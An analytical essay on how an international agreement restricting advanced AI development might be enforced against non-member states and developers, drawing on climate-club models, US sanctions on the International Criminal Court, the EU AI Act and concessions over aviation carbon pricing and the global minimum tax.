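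Economists call it free-riding when a state enjoys a shared benefit without contributing to it, and they have studied the problem mostly in environmental treaties. Since no institution can force a state to join, a treaty has to be self-enforcing. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes the usual test for this. An agreement is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. The paper also cites a 2019 model in which a country can be a member, a free-rider or a "supporter". Supporters participate differently from members and decide alone how much to cut emissions. This resembles partial cooperation, except that a member that reports without enforcing is still inside the agreement.

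The standard finding is that only small groups of cooperating countries are stable. Nordhaus calculates that a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output multiplied by the global damage per tonne of carbon dioxide. If the damage is $25 a tonne and the country has 10 per cent of world output, it charges $2.50 a tonne. A group that counts its members' combined damage charges more, but in his simple version of the model with identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable.

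A model in *Boon or Bane?* (Hagen and Schneider, 2017) helps to explain why a member might leave. Each member of a ten-country agreement cuts its emissions by ten times as much as it would alone. Because costs rise with the square of the cut, it pays a hundred times as much. If it leaves, it saves 99 per cent of that cost and still benefits from the other nine members' cuts.

### Climate clubs and retaliation

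Nordhaus proposes a Climate Club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make states join, so it does not depend on the carbon content of the goods. He tested the club in a model with 15 countries and regions, using 44 combinations of four carbon prices and 11 tariff rates from 0 to 10 per cent.

In his example of the United States, all the other high-income countries are in the club and the carbon price is $25. Without a tariff, the United States loses $1.2 billion a year if it joins and gains $7 billion if it stays out, so joining leaves it $8.2 billion worse off. With a 4 per cent tariff, it gains $35.5 billion if it joins and loses $8.6 billion if it stays out, so joining leaves it $44.1 billion better off.

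Most of that change comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States gains in trade as a member, because it can charge others the tariff. Without this gain, and all else unchanged, joining would be worth only $7.4 billion. Nordhaus stresses that his tariffs benefit the countries that impose them, whereas most sanctions also hurt the countries imposing them. The enforcement measures in an AI agreement look more like ordinary sanctions, because a host that disconnects a tenant loses rent and a chip exporter that refuses a licence loses a sale.

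No country joined a club that had no tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, every country joined if the tariff was 2 per cent or more. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff achieved over 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100, some countries stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff, because a higher carbon price makes membership more expensive without raising the cost of facing the tariff. The same would apply to an AI agreement that moved from compute reporting to a ban on large training runs, because members would have to give up much more while the penalty for staying out remained the same.

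Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he wants to amend trade law to prohibit retaliation. Hagen and Schneider drop this assumption and let every outsider charge the same tariff in return. Their main result depends on how many countries would impose tariffs on a state if it stays in the club and if it leaves. If k of N countries are in the club, a member faces tariffs from the N − k outsiders, but if it leaves, it faces tariffs from the k − 1 remaining members. The trade war therefore helps to keep it in only if k − 1 is greater than N − k, which means k must be greater than (N + 1)/2. With 15 equal countries, the trade war makes a club of nine more stable and a club of seven less stable.

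In a more detailed simulation with unequal regions, Hagen and Schneider put the threshold well above half of world output. An agreement with no members was also stable in every scenario with retaliation, because no country wanted to go first. At a carbon damage of $25 and a 2 per cent tariff, starting a club alone would cost the United States about $10 billion and China about $30 billion. *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, a summary of their later article, concludes that such a club needs both Europe and the United States.

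The climate model's threshold is less useful for AI than the reasoning behind it. In that model, retaliation weakens as the club grows, because each new member leaves one fewer outsider to retaliate. A dispute over an AI developer may involve only one outsider, the developer's home state, which stays outside however many other states join. A larger membership would then help only if it made the home state more cautious or spread the harm from retaliation over more countries. World output is also a poor measure of strength where a few states control the supply of chips.

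Even without retaliation, a threat against outsiders may not work. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models an embargo on free-riders in a world with two different groups of countries. The embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending on how much the groups differed.

Barrett's objections are more political. A treaty must attract members, make them comply and require them to change their behaviour substantially, and trying to secure one of these often weakens the others. If negotiators add penalties, governments may weaken the obligations so that the penalties never apply. More severe threats also tend to be less credible, and blunt trade restrictions in support of a treaty that outsiders consider unfair may start a trade war. He considers the trade ban in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987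 treaty on the ozone layer, a credible threat because it also kept production from moving to non-members. An import ban on AI services might be similarly credible if it protected members' companies from less regulated competitors.

Nordhaus presents his results as an extended example and warns of the danger to the trading system. His model leaves out catastrophic thresholds. He notes that if damage became unlimited beyond a certain level of emissions, many different combinations of countries could keep the world below that level, and an agreement might survive one departure but not several. People who want to halt work on superintelligence believe that AI has such a threshold, so this omission matters more for AI than for the gradual warming he modelled.

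### Models of AI agreements

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains the AI proposal closest to a climate club. It recommends that democracies let only AI services that meet verifiable safety standards into their markets. The paper predicts that export controls on chips will lose their effect as more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power that dangerous systems need. Access to customers would not lose value in this way. But the coalition would need to include the world's largest markets, so the proposal faces the same difficulty as a small climate club trying to grow.

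*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines whether the members of an AI agreement would keep to it themselves. In its model, each of two countries can comply or secretly advance. Monitoring catches a secret advance with probability 1 − e^(−mt), where m is the number of findings per month and t is the number of months in which detection is still possible. There must be enough monitoring to make cheating a bad gamble, but the monitoring must not cost more than the agreement is worth.

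In a worked example, cooperation is worth 1.5 units more than an open race, and an undetected breakout is worth 2.2 units more than a race. To deter a breakout, the number of findings per month (m) multiplied by the detection window in months (t) must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.38. Monitoring costs 27 units for each finding per month, so a country will accept at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings per month. Both conditions can hold only if the detection window is at least 6.9 months. With a three-month window, the monitoring needed for deterrence would cost more than twice what the agreement is worth. Even when both conditions hold, a race is still possible.

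This result shows that the five-member model, by treating c as a fixed cost, leaves out the link between c and detection. A cheap reporting system may attract members but be too weak to catch anyone. If faster AI development shortens the time available for detection, c may have to rise while the agreement is in force.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) is more optimistic. It proposes secure devices on AI chips that could check or enforce rules on their use, and it gives rough conditions for a stable agreement:

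- Members detect a defection early enough to keep the defector's chance of winning the race at 75 per cent or less.
- They believe that an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe.
- They value winning at less than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

At these limits a defector has little or nothing to gain. If a lost race and a catastrophe both count as worth nothing, defecting is worth about 1.01 (0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5), compared with 1 for the agreement. A government that put the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent would get 1.10 and might defect. The result depends heavily on how likely governments think a catastrophe is, and they disagree. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

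The companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), acknowledges that the model behind these conditions is simplistic. The model assumes a race mainly between two major states or blocs, and *Agreements Have a Clock* also has only two countries. Such models suit the United States and China better than a small member that hosts a data centre. The host has little prospect of winning a race, and its main worry may be what the tenant's government will do to it.

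## Retaliation by the developer's home government

In the five-member example, the harm each member suffered from retaliation was fixed. In practice, the home state decides how much harm to do and to whom. It can press members one at a time, for instance by cutting aid to a government that helps with enforcement. It can also target the body that runs the agreement, by freezing its money and forbidding companies to serve it. The United States has used both methods against the International Criminal Court, so the court's history is the fullest record of how members behave when a powerful non-member resists.

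Russia, Israel and Myanmar share the American objection that they never consented to the International Criminal Court. The United States objects more strongly because its forces operate in many member countries, according to the international lawyer Marc Weller in *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In the Myanmar case, the court's judges answered that the 120 states behind the Rome Statute could create an institution whose legal existence even non-members must recognise, much as the founders of the United Nations had done. Weller finds this argument "somewhat daring". Twenty or thirty governments that founded an AI agreement could hardly make the same argument, and would have to rely on each member's power over its own territory.

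### The non-surrender agreements

When the International Criminal Court began work in July 2002, the United States started asking governments to promise never to surrender Americans to it. It relied on Article 98(2) of the Rome Statute, which bars the court from asking a state to hand over a person if doing so would break the state's agreement with the country that sent the person there. Critics read the clause as covering only soldiers and officials whom a government sends abroad, but the American drafts covered all US nationals. A member that signed one of these agreements stayed in the court but promised in advance to refuse any request to surrender an American.

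President Bush signed the American Service-Members' Protection Act on 2 August 2002. From 1 July 2003, it ended US military aid to members of the International Criminal Court that had not signed an agreement protecting Americans from surrender to the court. The Act exempted NATO members and several other close allies, and the president could waive the cut for others. In December 2004 Congress also restricted some economic aid. The cuts therefore threatened mainly poorer members without a formal alliance with the United States.

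According to Cotton and Odongo (2007), about 100 states had reportedly signed by May 2007 and 54 had refused. These totals include states outside the court, which had made no promise to it and gave up little by signing. The court had 104 members at the time, so at most 54 members had openly refused, and at least 50 had either signed or taken no public position.

Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, used this campaign to study what governments do when someone challenges a commitment they have made. The United States approached both members and non-members of the court, so Kelley could compare the two groups under similar pressure. She combined statistical analysis of which states signed with evidence from government statements and interviews.

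American power and the threat of military sanctions led some states to sign, but Kelley found that they only partly explained which states did. Many governments that refused stressed the moral value of the court, and states with a strong rule of law at home stressed the importance of keeping their word. She concludes that governments' preferences are partly moral, and that treaties constrain the states that join them as well as selecting for states already inclined to comply.

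The difference between screening and constraining matters for predicting how members of an AI agreement would behave. If the treaty only screens, so that the governments that join are those that already like the court, members will refuse the American request more often than non-members even though membership itself has no effect. To show that the promise matters, a researcher has to compare members and non-members that value the court equally. The finding about the rule of law helps distinguish the two explanations, because if promises constrain, a law-abiding government should resist more strongly once it has joined, while respect for law gives a non-member no comparable reason to refuse.

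This evidence is still observational, and no researcher can fully measure how much a government valued the court before it joined. States with a strong rule of law also tend to be richer and to depend less on American aid, and many were NATO members that the law exempted, so some of their resistance may have carried little risk. A government that refuses for other reasons also has an incentive to cite its principles. Secrecy further complicates any count of signatures. One press report in Kelley's bibliography describes how Botswana, a member of the court, admitted to an agreement after days of denials.

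The study also measures promises rather than arrests. No member has yet had to decide whether to send an American to The Hague, and a government that refused to sign in 2003 might still have found a reason not to make the arrest. Under an AI agreement, a host government could similarly reject the home state's demand for immunity in public and then never cut off the tenant.

The aid cuts also harmed the United States, because they ended training programmes that gave it contacts in foreign armies. In 2006 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice complained that the policy was self-defeating, and between 2006 and 2008 the president and Congress removed the restrictions on military aid. Much of the penalty therefore ended for members that held out for three to five years. A host government under similar pressure over an AI developer may not be able to hold out that long if its companies need new chips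 every year and the home state controls the supply.

### Sanctions on the court and its staff

In 2020 the United States shifted its retaliation from members to the court's own staff, after judges allowed an investigation in Afghanistan that could have covered American forces and intelligence officers. That September it imposed sanctions on the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and one of her senior officials, Phakiso Mochochoko. President Biden ended the sanctions on 1 April 2021. Later that year a new prosecutor, Karim Khan, gave priority to crimes by the Taliban and Islamic State in Afghanistan and set aside the American part of the inquiry, citing limited resources. Because the sanctions had already ended, his decision does not show that they worked, but their supporters had little reason to think they had failed.

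President Trump signed a new order in February 2025. It followed the court's arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Israel is not a member either. The order allows sanctions on foreigners who take part in the court's efforts against Americans or certain allies, and on those who assist them. The United States has used it repeatedly:

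| Date | Whom the United States listed |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Karim Khan, the prosecutor at the time |
| June 2025 | Four judges |
| August 2025 | Two judges and both deputy prosecutors |
| December 2025 | Two judges |
| August 2026 | The court's president, Judge Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye |
| 9 October 2026 | The court itself |

By August 2026, US sanctions covered 13 people, including nine of the International Criminal Court's 18 judges, according to the court's count in Voice of Vienna's *EU Leaders Warn US Sanctions Threaten ICC Independence*. The law firm Steptoe counts 17 individuals "associated with the court" before October, apparently using a wider definition.

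A listing freezes the person's assets in the United States and bars Americans and American companies from dealing with them. Most of the people affected live in Europe but rely on American companies for everyday services. Common Dreams' *Trump vs. the ICC* (2026), an opinion article, mentions blocked credit cards and restricted access to digital services. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft replied that it had never suspended its services to the court. Later that year the court decided to move its office software to openDesk, a German open-source product.

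European companies have also withdrawn from dealings that no European law forbids, because they fear secondary sanctions, which are American penalties on a foreign company for doing business with someone on the sanctions list. According to The Brussels Times' *EU urged to shield global justice system from rising foreign pressure* (2026), a European Parliament report of November 2026 said that "overcompliance" by banks, insurers and digital service providers can block payments linked to the court's work. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warns that civil society groups may stop filing briefs, supplying evidence or representing victims. The coalition is campaigning for protection and has an interest in stressing the danger, but a group that needs an American bank, donor or software supplier does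 take a risk each time it helps the court.

Like the United States, Russia punishes cooperation with the International Criminal Court (ICC). Human Rights Watch (2025) notes that a Russian law makes such cooperation a crime, and that the Israeli parliament was discussing similar bills. In December 2025 a Moscow court convicted the ICC's prosecutor, Karim Khan, and eight of its judges in their absence. The ICC also suffered two sophisticated cyberattacks aimed at espionage, in September 2023 and June 2025.

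#### The deadline of April 2027

The decision to list the whole court increased the risks for every member. Steptoe's *Understanding U.S. Sanctions Against The International Criminal Court* (2026) explains that Americans may no longer deal with the court unless a licence or exemption applies. The US Treasury issued four licences the same day. One allows existing business to continue or wind down for 180 days, until 7 April 2027. The others cover certain telecommunications and enterprise software, pension payments, and the detention of specified individuals.

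The State Department said it had allowed the 180 days for members to make "meaningful progress" on American concerns, and that it could adjust the period depending on the results. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said more bluntly, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." The court's judges cannot bargain over its jurisdiction, but the members can amend the Rome Statute, set the budget and promise not to make particular arrests. The United States has therefore used an attack on the court to bring all 125 members into negotiations at once.

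The American campaign has moved from punishing only the members that resist towards punishing all members. In the five-member example, this is how a home state destroys an agreement. In 2003 a member could escape punishment by signing an immunity agreement with the United States, but in 2026 even a member that offers full immunity would lose the benefits of the court if the court lost access to its banks and software.

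#### How members responded

Member governments mostly responded with statements. Within a day of the October listing, the EU said that it "deeply regrets" the decision and was ready to take "all the necessary measures" (The Brussels Times, *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system*). It also welcomed the US's willingness to talk. Eight countries, including Canada, Denmark and Germany, issued a joint protest. At the UN on 2 November, the EU called for the sanctions to be lifted immediately and said that the delay had created "space for diplomacy" (The Brussels Times, *EU urges immediate lifting of sanctions against ICC, warns of 'chilling effect'*, 2026).

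The EU's strongest legal tool is its 1996 blocking statute. *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by the Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq, explains that the statute forbids people and companies in the EU to comply, directly or indirectly, with the foreign laws listed in its annex. A business that suffers losses because someone else complied can claim damages. To cover the International Criminal Court (ICC), the EU would add the American order of February 2025 to the annex. Social Europe's *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* notes that the Commission can do this by delegated act, which needs no vote in favour from the Parliament or the member governments.

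Belgium and Slovenia said they would press for the statute's activation after the United States sanctioned four judges, one of them Slovenian, according to TRT World's *EU reaffirms support for International Criminal Court amid US sanctions*. The Commission did not act. In early November, Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) again urged the Commission to activate the statute before the American licence expires. On 9 November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the statute a last resort, and the Commission gave no date for a decision, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). On 25 November the European Parliament called for the statute's activation by 438 votes to 168, with 38 abstentions.

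Experience gives the EU some reason for caution. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU added them to the annex, but many large European companies left Iran anyway. A bank with an American business could lose far more in the United States than it could earn in Iran. The law is also hard to enforce. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may generally end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the foreign sanctions, it may have to prove that it was not.

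Social Europe argues that the court's position is different because a firm that supplies meals or electricity in The Hague may have no American business. Such a firm can safely ignore the United States and would benefit from a clear legal duty to do so. This seems right for caterers but is less persuasive for banks and software companies, whose services the court would find hardest to replace.

The court's members moved their annual assembly in December from New York to The Hague because sanctions and American visa restrictions made it difficult for people to attend. Speaking there for all 27 EU governments, the Irish attorney general, Rossa Fanning, again demanded an immediate end to the sanctions but announced no specific protective measures, according to ABC Color's *La UE se declara dispuesta a adoptar “todas las medidas necesarias”* (2026). Nearly two years after the order, the EU's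 members still supported the court politically and remained members, but had not yet used the law that would oblige their own companies to keep working with it.

An AI agreement's body would have some of the same weaknesses and a few of its own. It would need banks, cloud storage and office software, and the main suppliers are based in the United States, which is also the most likely home state of a developer in a dispute. Sanctions could also affect its sources of information. Suppose an American company's subsidiary owns the data centre in the host state. Host law requires the subsidiary to report the tenant's computing power, but if the United States has sanctioned the agreement's body, the parent company may break American law by helping to send the report. The host government could reduce this risk by collecting the report itself and passing it on, which is a good reason for an agreement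 to route reports through national authorities. Sanctions could still affect the officials who pass the reports on.

The comparison may exaggerate how quickly a home state would go this far. The United States acted against the court over the possible imprisonment of its soldiers and of an ally's prime minister, and it sanctioned the institution itself only after the court had existed for 24 years. A dispute over a rented data centre would probably seem less serious, unless the home state considered the developer vital to its national security.

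### The EU AI Act and American pressure

The EU AI Act is the closest example in AI of a group of states applying common rules to outside developers. It is EU law rather than an agreement that other countries can join, and it regulates access to a market. But when the Commission penalises an American or Chinese company under the Act, all 27 member governments have to share the consequences.

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act applies the law to any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act also applies to foreign providers and users of a system if its output is used in the EU. A developer outside the EU that offers a general-purpose model there must normally appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the technical documents and answers to the authorities. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training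 took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A company that trains a model outside the EU and never offers it in the EU has none of these duties.

Developers' duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to take the following steps:

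1. It can request documents and information from the developer.
2. If the answers are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. It can ask the developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can impose a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer can incur this fine simply by ignoring a request or giving misleading answers.

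For a developer with annual revenue of 20 billion euros, the maximum fine is 600 million euros. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission's power over older systems is still limited.

These powers are too new to have much of a record, but the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests how quickly cases might move. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it 120 million euros in December 2025. At that pace, an AI Act case opened in August 2026 would reach a fine in the summer of 2028, several model generations later. A request for information takes much less time and is probably the most important power in the first years, because it can produce facts that the EU's member states could not obtain on their own.

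The United States began to resist EU digital rules well before the Commission gained these powers. Most of its actions in 2025 were threats, and most concerned laws other than the AI Act:

| Date | American action | European rules in dispute | Threat or measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose its draft code of practice for general-purpose AI | AI Act | Neither: a diplomatic complaint |
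| August 2025 | President Trump warned countries with digital taxes or digital market rules of extra tariffs and limits on chip exports | Digital taxes, online platform and market laws | Threat |
| September 2025 | After the EU fined Google 2.95 billion euros, he threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs | Competition law | Threat |
| December 2025 | The US Trade Representative warned of fees or restrictions on European service companies, and named SAP, Spotify and Mistral among others | Digital rules in general | Threat |
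| December 2025 | The State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton | Mainly rules on online content | Measure taken |

All of this happened before August 2026, so none of it can be a response to an enforcement decision under the AI Act. The Commission published its code of practice in July 2025 despite the American letter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. At least at that stage, most leading American developers were more willing to cooperate than their government. However, a voluntary code is a weak test of that willingness, because a company gives up far less by signing one than by withdrawing a model.

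The threats of August and December 2025 resemble what members of an AI agreement might face. A limit on chip exports would hurt European data centres in response to the EU's treatment of American platforms. By acting on its warning to Mistral, the United States would retaliate within the AI industry itself. The entry ban on Breton followed the approach used against the court's staff, and it showed that officials may be punished personally even after they leave office.

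But the EU has an advantage that most agreements lack. The Commission decides cases and imposes fines on behalf of all 27 member states, so the United States cannot end a case by persuading the Irish or Dutch government to ignore it. The 27 also have a common trade policy, so they can respond together to a tariff on one country's goods. National governments can still lobby the Commission to go slowly, and a country with large exports to the United States has a strong reason to do so. This would be difficult to detect, because an investigation the Commission never opens leaves no public decision. Western governments' concessions to the United States on tax, shipping and aviation are easier to document, because the governments wrote them into formal rules.

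### A coalition of middle powers

One proposal would make the conflict with the superpowers open from the start. Middle powers, meaning states that cannot win an AI race or stop one alone, would form a coalition to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. Unlike MIRI's draft treaty, the coalition would begin without the United States or China. According to the proposal, the middle powers' present alternative is to ally themselves with a superpower and hope that it both avoids disaster and respects their sovereignty afterwards.

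Members would accept a system of inspection like the one in MIRI's draft. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to states outside the system, and imports of AI services from them. If one of those states carried out increasingly dangerous AI research, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and recognise a right of self-defence against it. This argument has the same legal weaknesses as in MIRI's draft.

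The agreement would not take effect until its signatories represented at least 20 per cent of world economic output and 20 per cent of world population. Governments could therefore sign early without provoking a superpower while the group was still weak. The EU and India together would narrowly pass both thresholds, with the EU supplying most of the output and India most of the people. Such a group would include ASML, which has a monopoly on lithography machines, but none of the main designers or manufacturers of AI chips. It would also be exposed to American retaliation, since American companies supply much of its cloud computing and software.

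The drafters expect the coalition to spread as trade restrictions make it more expensive to stay out. They hope each superpower would eventually see that it could badly weaken the other by joining, and that the last one outside would have to follow. Hagen and Schneider's threshold for a stable climate club is well over half of world output, which gives some reason for doubt, since a coalition with 20 per cent of output would face retaliation from the countries with the other 80 per cent.

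Members would impose each penalty together, under rules fixed in advance. The drafters say this makes the penalties predictable and ensures that any retaliation falls on all members. The penalties could plausibly be predictable, but the agreement cannot ensure that retaliation is shared, because the superpower chooses which members to retaliate against.

Suppose each of five members gains 7 from an agreement, and the developer's home state can inflict losses totalling 20. If it spreads the losses evenly, each member loses 4 and still gains 3, so all of them stay. If it inflicts all 20 on one member, that member has a net loss of 13 and leaves. The other four could keep it in by paying it 3.25 each, which would leave each of them with 3.75. So the coalition can survive concentrated retaliation if its members have agreed beforehand to share the losses. They would need a common fund, guaranteed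 loans or shared supplies of chips, because a rule that they all impose sanctions on the same day does not compensate the member that is targeted.

A critic raised this problem in an online discussion of the proposal, arguing that the United States has many ways to press governments separately and can make it attractive to be among the first to defect. One of the drafters accepted the point and said the first version had not dealt with it for lack of time. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Like the withdrawal penalty in the five-member example, these might keep members in but discourage governments from joining if they expect American pressure.

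His other reply was that the coalition needs leaders who really believe in the danger. Money may easily tempt a government that joined for a trade advantage. It is harder to bribe one that expects superintelligence to cause extinction or leave its own state effectively dissolved by the United States. This fits Kelley's finding that many governments resisted the United States because they valued the court for moral reasons, though refusing to sign a promise about hypothetical arrests was much easier than enduring an embargo.

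The same critic doubted that economic pressure would work at all if American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, since they would accept enormous losses for a chance of decisive advantage. The drafter largely agreed, but thought the harsher economic measures might slow the superpowers' programmes and give the coalition time to prepare a military deterrent, which he believed had a good chance of working. Members would then be risking war with a nuclear power, a far more serious consequence than any the United States has imposed on the court's members or the EU.

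## Exemptions and postponements granted to non-members' companies

A government that fears retaliation can ask the other members to change the rule instead of defying the home state or leaving the agreement. They may exempt the companies that the home state wants to protect, or postpone the date the rule takes effect. Every member can then stay and comply in full, because the agreement no longer requires the contested step. In the data centre example, the host would keep reporting the tenant's computing power, but the council would let tenants from that home state keep their access.

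The five-member example helps explain why an exemption is attractive. If the members exempt the developer and retaliation stops, each gets 7, which is more than even member 1 gets by enforcing. The example leaves out any benefit from stopping the developer, so suppose enforcement is worth a further 4 to each member. Members 1 and 2, who lose 1 and 3 to retaliation, now want to enforce. Members 3, 4 and 5, who lose 5, 7 and 9, still prefer the exemption, and they have a majority.

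Governments have made concessions of this kind over aviation, corporate tax and shipping. The United States was a leading objector each time.

### Aviation: the EU's carbon market

Under the EU's emissions trading system, companies must surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. From January 2012 the EU applied the system to nearly all flights that took off from or landed at its airports, whatever the airline's nationality. A flight from San Francisco to London needed allowances for the whole distance, including the part over the United States and the Atlantic.

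American airlines challenged the law in a British court, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. The Court upheld the law in December 2011. It reasoned that the scheme applied to an aircraft only when it used an EU airport, where the EU clearly had jurisdiction, and that the EU could then count emissions from the entire flight. Members of an AI agreement could similarly argue that once a developer offers a model in their market, they may consider training done in the developer's home country.

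Nearly all foreign airlines complied with the law at first. They had to report their 2011 emissions by 31 March 2012, and governments received more than 1,200 reports, according to a European Commission release that Mondo Visione reprinted. Eco-Business' *China, India airlines fail to comply with Europe’s carbon rules* reports that ten airlines missed the deadline, eight of them Chinese and two Indian. Together they accounted for less than 3 per cent of the sector's emissions. Another 24 governments had joined China and India in a group opposing the scheme, but their airlines all reported on time, according to AEF's *Over 99% of operators are complying with EU ETS requirements* (2012).

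This is good evidence that companies may report to a regime their own governments reject. It is weaker evidence about enforcement, because the airlines owed no allowances for 2011. An airline could file its figures, keep its access to European airports and put off the dispute over payment.

The objecting governments focused on stopping their airlines from paying. China's aviation regulator forbade its airlines to join the EU scheme without permission. The US Congress passed a law requiring the Secretary of Transportation to bar American airlines from the scheme if he found this was in the public interest. Destination 2050, an alliance of European aviation industry groups, lists the American ban and threats to aircraft sales among the reactions that made the EU retreat.

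In November 2012 the Commission proposed to "stop the clock" by not enforcing the rules for a year on flights between the EU and the rest of the world. President Obama signed the American law two weeks later, so the EU made its offer before the United States had any legal power to order its airlines not to comply. The pause was meant to give the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) time to agree on a worldwide measure. Sandbag, a climate policy group, notes that full coverage was due to return if ICAO made no progress at its 2013 assembly (Sandbag, 2016). Instead, the EU extended the pause three times, most recently to the end of 2026.

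Most airlines surrendered allowances for their 2012 flights within Europe, according to Sandbag. They reported 84 million tonnes of emissions and received 71 million free allowances, enough to cover about 85 per cent. But the EU had originally capped aviation emissions at about 213 million tonnes for 2012, so the concession removed roughly three-fifths of the emissions the EU had meant to cover. The concession also ended the duty to report those emissions, so the EU lost its own information about long-haul flights for several years. Airlines began to report emissions from international flights in 2019 under ICAO's scheme, CORSIA, but this information depended on the states that had objected, because airlines report to their home governments, which pass totals on to ICAO.

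CORSIA is also a weaker measure. From 2028 it will require airlines to buy offsets only for emissions above 85 per cent of their 2019 level, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond explains in *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*. EU law required the Commission to review CORSIA by July 2026 and, if it was still too weak, to propose a wider European scheme. The Commission found that it was, and on 17 July proposed that from 2029 the European scheme cover departing flights to destinations within 5,000 kilometres.

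A limit at that distance would cover flights to Turkey and the Gulf but not those to the United States, China, India, Brazil and Japan. De Briant (2026), in *EU expands aviation carbon market as doubts grow over global emissions rules*, says the limit is meant to avoid another backlash from the United States and China. The campaign group Transport & Environment estimates in *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport* that 57 per cent of Europe's aviation emissions would carry a carbon price in 2029. The group supports the proposal as a first step.

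Even this smaller extension faces opposition. ICAO objects in its *CORSIA Newsletter July 2026* (2026) that it would duplicate and undermine the global scheme. Before the review, several EU governments argued, in a paper to the Council of the EU, that the European system should stay limited to flights within Europe. The American Action Forum, a US think tank, warns that conflicting laws could leave American airlines in "legal gridlock". The proposal still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member governments.

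### Tax: the global minimum rate

The global minimum tax is meant to ensure that corporate groups with annual revenue of 750 million euros or more pay at least 15 per cent on their profits in every country where they operate. Around 140 governments, including the United States, agreed its outline in October 2021, and many began to apply it in 2024. The US Congress never put it into law, so for the participating countries, groups based in the United States were in effect companies from a non-member state.

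If a group pays less than 15 per cent in some country, three rules decide who collects the difference:

1. The country where the group earned the profit can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. Otherwise, the country of the parent company can collect it under the income inclusion rule.
3. If neither does so, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

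The undertaxed profits rule gives the system its hold on outsiders. Suppose a group earns 1,000 million euros in a non-participating home state and pays 10 per cent there. The top-up is 5 per cent, or 50 million euros. The countries that apply the rule divide this according to how many of the group's employees and how much of its physical property each of them has. A country with 20 per cent of the employees and 30 per cent of the property collects a quarter, or 12.5 million. If another country abandons the rule, its share passes to those that still apply it and the group still owes 50 million. (The example leaves out a deduction for staff and property.)

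If one country refuses to apply the tax rule, the company saves nothing as long as some others continue. The United States therefore needed a concession from the participating countries as a group. An import ban on AI products, by contrast, weakens when one member ignores it.

The United States objected that foreign governments could tax profits an American company had earned at home, where credits for research and other activities can bring its rate below 15 per cent. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a retaliatory tax, known as section 899, as part of a larger budget bill. It would have raised American tax rates on people and companies from countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule or certain digital taxes. The increase would have started at 5 percentage points and risen by 5 points a year, to a maximum of 20. The tax threatened ordinary investors and businesses that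 had no part in the dispute.

In June the G7 reached an understanding that participating countries would exempt US-based groups, and Congress dropped section 899. On 5 January 2026 the wider group of governments agreed to put the understanding into effect. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the official reasoning was that US law already taxes American companies' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. The accounting firm EY (2026) explains that, for financial years from 2026, US-based groups are exempt from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule but still owe domestic top-up taxes.

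The effect depends on where a US-based group earns its profits. The table assumes profits of 1,000 million euros in each place. It again leaves out any US tax on foreign profits and the deduction for staff and property.

| Where the group earns the profit | Rate it pays there | Top-up under the full rules | Top-up under the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country with a domestic top-up tax | 12% | 30 million, to that country | 30 million, to that country |
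| A low-tax country without one | 5% | 100 million, to other participating countries | None |
| The United States | 13% | 20 million, to other participating countries | None |

In the case in the table's last row, the participating countries had not yet collected anything when the exemption began. A temporary rule had shielded profits earned in the United States until the end of 2025, and the exemption replaced it just as the first real test of enforcement was due.

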